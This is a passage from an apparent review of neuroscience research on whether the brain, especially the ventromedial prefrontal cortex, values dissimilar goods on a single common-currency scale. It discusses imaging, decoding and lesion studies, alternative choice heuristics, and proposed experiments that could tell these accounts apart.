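### One region for many goods

Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) provided the standard demonstration of overlap in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*. They scanned people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. Activity in the vmPFC correlated with the value of each kind of good, and activity in one area within it correlated with the value of all three.

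The two-voxel example shows why the values of two kinds of goods can correlate with activity in the same brain region without lying on a single dimension. Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima (2019), in *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, inferred from such correlations that the value behind purchases has a single dimension. Their 27 participants bid for books that people buy either for pleasure or for practical use, and the values of both kinds correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward.

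Some overlap doesn't involve value. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015), snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and environmental proposals all produced similar overall activation when people viewed them. These are average responses to each kind of good, which could be the same whether or not the response grows with value.

A brain region can also respond to two goods in opposite ways. *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards* (2025) reports on 20 people who used cannabis almost daily. Activity in their vmPFC rose with the value of cannabis and fell with the value of snacks, both when they saw the options and when they chose. If this activity were a score for each option, improving a snack would have lowered its score. The vmPFC might instead encode the difference between two values. Three of the four effects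 were only narrowly significant (p-values between 0.035 and 0.047), so the finding needs replication.

### Training on one kind of good and testing on another

*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) says that overlap is consistent with a common currency but does not prove it. It cites two decoding experiments as stronger evidence.

In one study, 13 participants in Dublin saw 40 snacks, 40 consumer goods such as books and DVDs, and 40 sums of money. They bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of receiving each item. The auction's rules made it best to bid what that chance was worth to them. For each person, the researchers split each kind of item into a high-value and a low-value half. They subtracted the overall rise in activity with value, so that classifiers could not rely on the kind of signal that Chib and colleagues had found. They then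 trained the classifiers to distinguish the halves by patterns of activity across voxels.

In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on any one of three kinds of item could predict the value of the other two. Its predictions were significant for all six pairings of training and test kinds, although the joint test gave a modest t-value of 2.40. Lower down, in medial orbitofrontal cortex, activity in one area predicted only the value of food, and activity in another predicted only the value of consumer goods. The brain may therefore compute values specific to each kind of good and then convert them into a more general form.

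Movement could explain part of this result. A bid of zero required no button press, so a classifier might have learned to detect the press. Without the zero bids, the effect was weaker (t = 1.94) and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the researchers also found a general value code in the data from Chib and colleagues, whose participants had to respond on every trial.

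More basically, the experiment could not test whether food and consumer goods were at the right levels relative to each other. The average bid was €1.47 for food and €1.97 for consumer goods. Splitting each kind at its own median prevented the classifier from using the kind of item as a clue to its value, but also removed this difference. A good snack and a good book both counted as "high", even if the person would have paid twice as much for the book. The rule network from the four-option example would pass such a test because it records size in the same way for A and B options, even though it never trades one kind against the other.

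The other experiment used imagined pleasure instead of bids. In *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories* (2014), Gross, Woelbert and colleagues asked people to imagine enjoying snacks and activities such as going out for drinks, playing sports or daydreaming. Decoders trained on prefrontal activity for snacks predicted preferences among activities, and vice versa. Decoders also predicted the preferences of people whose data they had not been trained on. Gross and colleagues conclude that the scale is comparable between individuals. But a decoder can predict which snacks another person prefers even if the same prefrontal activity means different amounts of pleasure in the two people.

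Similar codes may exist outside the vmPFC. In a Caltech doctoral dissertation, Cross found that several prefrontal areas use the same value code for single items and bundles of items. Such signals can be faint in fMRI. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals* (2023), a decoder trained on vmPFC activity in 35 people correctly identified the expected reward, out of three, 35% of the time, where chance was 33%. The vmPFC also held information about the task's context, so a decoder trained there could use context as well as value.

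Both cross-category experiments used only things that people want, so it is unclear whether the decoders detect value or saliency. Saliency is how much something matters, whether good or bad, and it affects attention and arousal. Better rewards are usually also more salient, but a large loss is highly salient and has low value. A decoder trained on snacks should therefore score a large loss lower than a small one if it detects value, and higher if it detects saliency. An imaging experiment designed to separate value from saliency linked activity in medial orbitofrontal cortex to value, but the cross-category decoders need the same check.

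### Exchange rates between money and faces

The decoding experiments did not test whether brain activity reflects the rate at which a person would exchange one good for another. Suppose one person would pay 10 cents to look at an attractive face and another would pay only 1 cent. If both brains score faces and money on a shared scale, faces should produce more activity relative to money in the first person than in the second. This prediction does not follow from a decoder's ability to rank faces against other faces.

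In *Distinct value signals in anterior and posterior ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Smith, Hayden and colleagues (2010) found that activity in the posterior vmPFC tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces. The signal was present even when participants had no explicit choice to make, so it is unlikely to be just a by-product of choosing. A separate part of the vmPFC represented experienced value, or how rewarding people found what they received. An area can therefore respond to how much people enjoy two rewards without matching the rate at which they trade them. Smith and colleagues conclude that people decide by comparing values in "a common, relative currency".

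Clithero and colleagues (2011) found that a classifier's performance on vmPFC activity varied with people's preferences between the two kinds of reward in the experiment. This would make sense if the area represents how much each reward is worth, but it could also happen because people pay more attention to the kind of reward they prefer.

Differences between people can show that those who value faces more also respond to them more strongly, but not that equal activity means equal worth within one person. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, state the stricter prediction that two objects should be equally desirable if they produce equal activation. They report that activity in value regions can predict which of two items a person prefers, at least when the difference in value is fairly large. This finding leaves out pairs of nearly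 equal value, which are the most informative because an exchange rate is the point at which two goods are equally attractive.

### People with damage to the region

Imaging cannot show whether people need the vmPFC to trade one good for another. Non-invasive brain stimulation mostly reaches the brain's surface, so the best causal evidence comes from people with brain damage. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews group studies of these patients published since 1990.

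Group studies of patients with frontal-lobe damage show milder problems with choice than the classic cases suggest. Phineas Gage, whose frontal lobes were damaged when an iron rod passed through his skull, reportedly refused $1,000 for a few pebbles. A patient known as EVR could spend hours comparing restaurants and still not decide where to eat. In the group studies, most patients chose readily. Some studies found slightly more preference cycles than in healthy people, and others found no increase. When patients made the same choices repeatedly, their preferences were more variable but still fundamentally transitive.

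Noisier scores on a shared scale would produce more cycles, so the increase after brain damage doesn't establish that the patients have lost that scale. The evaluator network in the four-option example produced cycles 21% of the time when asked about each pair once, although its scores never changed. Electrical stimulation during the second offer similarly made monkeys' choices less consistent without changing their exchange rates between juices.

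The results for other trade-offs are mixed. Some studies found that patients were less willing to wait for a larger reward, and others found no difference. Results for risk are also mixed. The clearest deficits appear when values change. For example, patients who had eaten their fill of a food kept choosing the cues associated with it. Monkeys with damage to central orbitofrontal cortex also had trouble adjusting to such changes.

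Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may influence choices without being essential to them. It may matter most when an option's value depends on how its attributes combine, so that adding up their separate values gives the wrong answer. This could help explain why patients weighed the qualities of artworks unusually in one study but judged houses normally in another.

These studies don't rule out a larger role for the vmPFC. Most had about ten patients or fewer, and most of the patients had damage on only one side, so the intact side could have compensated. A more specific test would compare how the same patients choose between goods of one kind and between goods of different kinds. If the vmPFC is where different goods first receive comparable values, damage to it should disrupt choices between a snack and a book more than choices between two snacks of similar worth.

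### Value signals in many regions

Another objection is that value signals are too common for a correlation to identify a common currency. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point out that researchers have found them in areas for planning movements and even in primary visual cortex. They consider three explanations:

1. Several regions perform the same valuation. Stott and Redish think this unlikely, because the signals differ in subtle ways.
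2. Value modulates other signals. A visual neuron may respond more strongly to a valuable target, for example, because the animal pays more attention to it.
3. The brain has several decision systems, each with its own way of computing value, and different tasks rely on different systems.

Timing also complicates the case for the vmPFC. In a monkey experiment that Stott and Redish discuss, activity in the ventral striatum predicted the animal's decision before the choice period, while activity in the vmPFC did not. Signals related to the value of the chosen action appeared earlier in the striatum than in the vmPFC. The later vmPFC signal could therefore represent the value of the option already chosen.

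The objection is strongest against the idea of one central area. A common currency requires only a single scale, which several regions could share, just as several banks can keep accounts in euros. The test is whether the regions' signals agree. If the striatum rated a snack above a book and the vmPFC rated the book higher, the brain would need some way to settle the conflict. Stott and Redish ask whether such conflicts could cause familiar irrationalities, such as framing effects. Recording both regions while a person's preferences change would show whether the values in the two regions change together.

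### Explanations without economic value

Benjamin Hayden, who co-authored the 2010 study of exchange rates, later became a leading critic of this interpretation. In 2021, he and Yael Niv argued that the data are consistent with accounts in which the brain never computes economic value. In one such account, the brain chooses by a learned policy, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. A policy signal can correlate with value because people tend to choose what they value.

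*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) describes another account, a heuristic that picks the option that is better on the attribute where the options vary most. This heuristic reproduces the predictions of many value-based models.

With two options and two equally weighted attributes, this heuristic always makes the same choice as an evaluator. Suppose option x leads option y by d₁ on one attribute and d₂ on the other, where a negative number means x is behind. An evaluator that adds the attributes picks x if d₁ + d₂ is positive. The heuristic uses only the larger gap, and the larger gap determines whether the sum is positive or negative. The two methods can differ only when there are more attributes. If x leads by 3 on one attribute and trails by 2 on each of two others, the heuristic picks x, while the evaluator picks y because the total is −1.

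An experiment with two attributes could therefore produce choices that fit a value scale, and brain activity that correlates with the fitted values, even if the brain used the heuristic. Defenders of the value scale reply that the heuristic fails for goods of different kinds. To decide whether a snack and a book differ more in taste or in usefulness, the brain would first have to measure taste and usefulness in comparable units. This is a good objection to that heuristic, but it doesn't rule out methods that only count the attributes on which each option is better.

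Vlaev and colleagues (2011) included such methods in a broader classification of models, which Walasek and Brown summarise. Models of the first type compute a value for each option and then choose. Models of the second type also compute values, but comparisons between the options affect those values. Models of the third type choose by comparing options, without computing values in the usual sense.

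In decision by sampling, the rank-based theory described earlier, people judge an option by comparing it with others. Walasek and Brown give the example of a person who judges their income by recalling two lower incomes and six higher ones, so it ranks at 2/8, or 0.25. If the person also recalls four more low incomes, the rank rises to 6/12, or 0.5, although the income is the same. Brain activity that followed this rank would correlate with the person's satisfaction, but it would not be a fixed score for the income.

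Range adaptation in monkeys counts against a simple version of this theory, because the animals' preferences between juices did not change with the range of values on offer. If the monkeys had ranked each amount only against other recent amounts of the same juice, the rate at which they traded one juice for another should usually have changed with the range.

### Goods that share no scale

Walasek and Brown's own, more radical proposal is that people compare goods only with respect to a covering value, a standard that applies in a particular context, and that no higher scale connects different covering values.

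Walasek and Brown illustrate this with two candidates for a university job. Candidate A has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. In their view, no fact determines whether A's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs B's 3-point lead in teaching. A committee that cares about both research and teaching can only prioritize one or count how many covering values each candidate wins on.

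Trade-offs within a covering value are still possible. Suppose one standard deviation more extraversion improves teaching by 0.7, and one standard deviation more conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. One standard deviation of extraversion is then worth 1.75 standard deviations of conscientiousness for teaching. The rate for research could be different, and there would be no way to convert between teaching and research.

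Counting wins can produce preference cycles even without noise. In one of Walasek and Brown's examples, three apartments come in a different order on each attribute:

| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. In another of Walasek and Brown's examples, with seven attributes, apartment 1 has the best total rank of the three apartments, but apartment 3 beats it once apartment 2 is removed. People show cycles and reversals of this kind, which Walasek and Brown take as evidence that people lack a universal scale.

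Walasek and Brown's evidence has other explanations. For instance, they note that the amount people pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have. A shared scale could also produce this if each euro is worth less to someone who has more money. A change of covering value could explain almost any preference reversal after the fact, so the theory makes a clear prediction only if the researcher knows which covering value applies. Walasek and Brown expect reversals to disappear when people know which attribute should matter most, but they present this as a thought experiment.

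Walasek and Brown also answer an objection from Baron, who imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. Treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000, and she would accept it without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh the two dangers. Walasek and Brown reply that a rule without trade-offs could also give consistent answers. Varying both dangers would help distinguish these explanations. If she weighs them on one scale, the largest risk of miscarriage she accepts should rise steadily with the danger of the infection. If she follows a rule with a fixed limit, she should accept the same risk for a mild infection as for a severe one.

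The imaging experiments provide little evidence about this proposal, because most of them impose a single covering value. Participants who bid for snacks and books have to express both values in euros, and participants who imagine pleasure rate everything by pleasure. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (2021) similarly criticizes most earlier studies for not varying people's goals and for measuring value only as money or pleasantness. Its example is a castaway choosing between a wooden chair and a metal one, who wants to burn the chair rather than sit on it.

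The brain may treat moral principles differently from ordinary goods. In an experiment that Brosch and Sander describe, people rated how important they found behaviour such as correcting injustice, and how much they liked activities such as playing tennis. The activities engaged the vmPFC and other value regions, while the principles more strongly engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum. But the participants answered a different question about each and never had to trade one against the other. In other experiments, the usual value regions were active when people gave money to charity, which does involve such a trade.

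### Results that would separate these accounts

The covering-value and common-currency accounts differ when two goals matter at once. Changing a person's goal is not enough to separate them, because on either account a wooden chair can be worth more as firewood than as furniture. In the hiring example, a shared scale implies that a larger lead in research for one candidate requires a larger lead in teaching for the other to offset it. A committee that counts wins gives each candidate one win, however large the leads are.

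The other alternatives also make predictions that differ from those of a common currency:

| Test | Common currency | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One option leads by 3 on one attribute and trails by 2 on two others of equal weight | The person picks the other option | The largest-gap heuristic picks the first option |
| The researcher adds many poor snacks to the session | A given snack still trades for the same book | Under decision by sampling, the snack rises in rank and can beat a better book |
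| Two goals apply, and one option's lead on the first grows | The lead needed on the second grows too | With separate covering values, the choice follows one goal or the number of wins |
| The person eats their fill of one snack | Its exchange rates with all other goods fall by the same factor | A learned policy may keep making some of the old choices |

A person's choices could fit a single scale even if the brain never represents one, so the researcher would also need to predict those choices from brain activity. The decoder should be trained on brain responses to items shown one at a time, and it should keep the differences in level between kinds of goods. It should then predict, for each person, how much of one good is worth a given amount of another, in pairs that person has never compared.

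Suppose a person values a snack and a book at €2 each, and the snack's value falls to €1 after a meal. The decoder's reading for the snack should fall to the level of other goods worth €1, while its reading for the book stays the same. The person should now want two snacks for the book, provided the second snack is worth as much as the first. If the reading depended on which other snacks were in the session, or matched the person's trades under only one goal, it would support ranks or covering values. Even a perfect match would not settle the causal question. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (2026) still says only that medial orbitofrontal cortex "potentially" converts values into a common currency.
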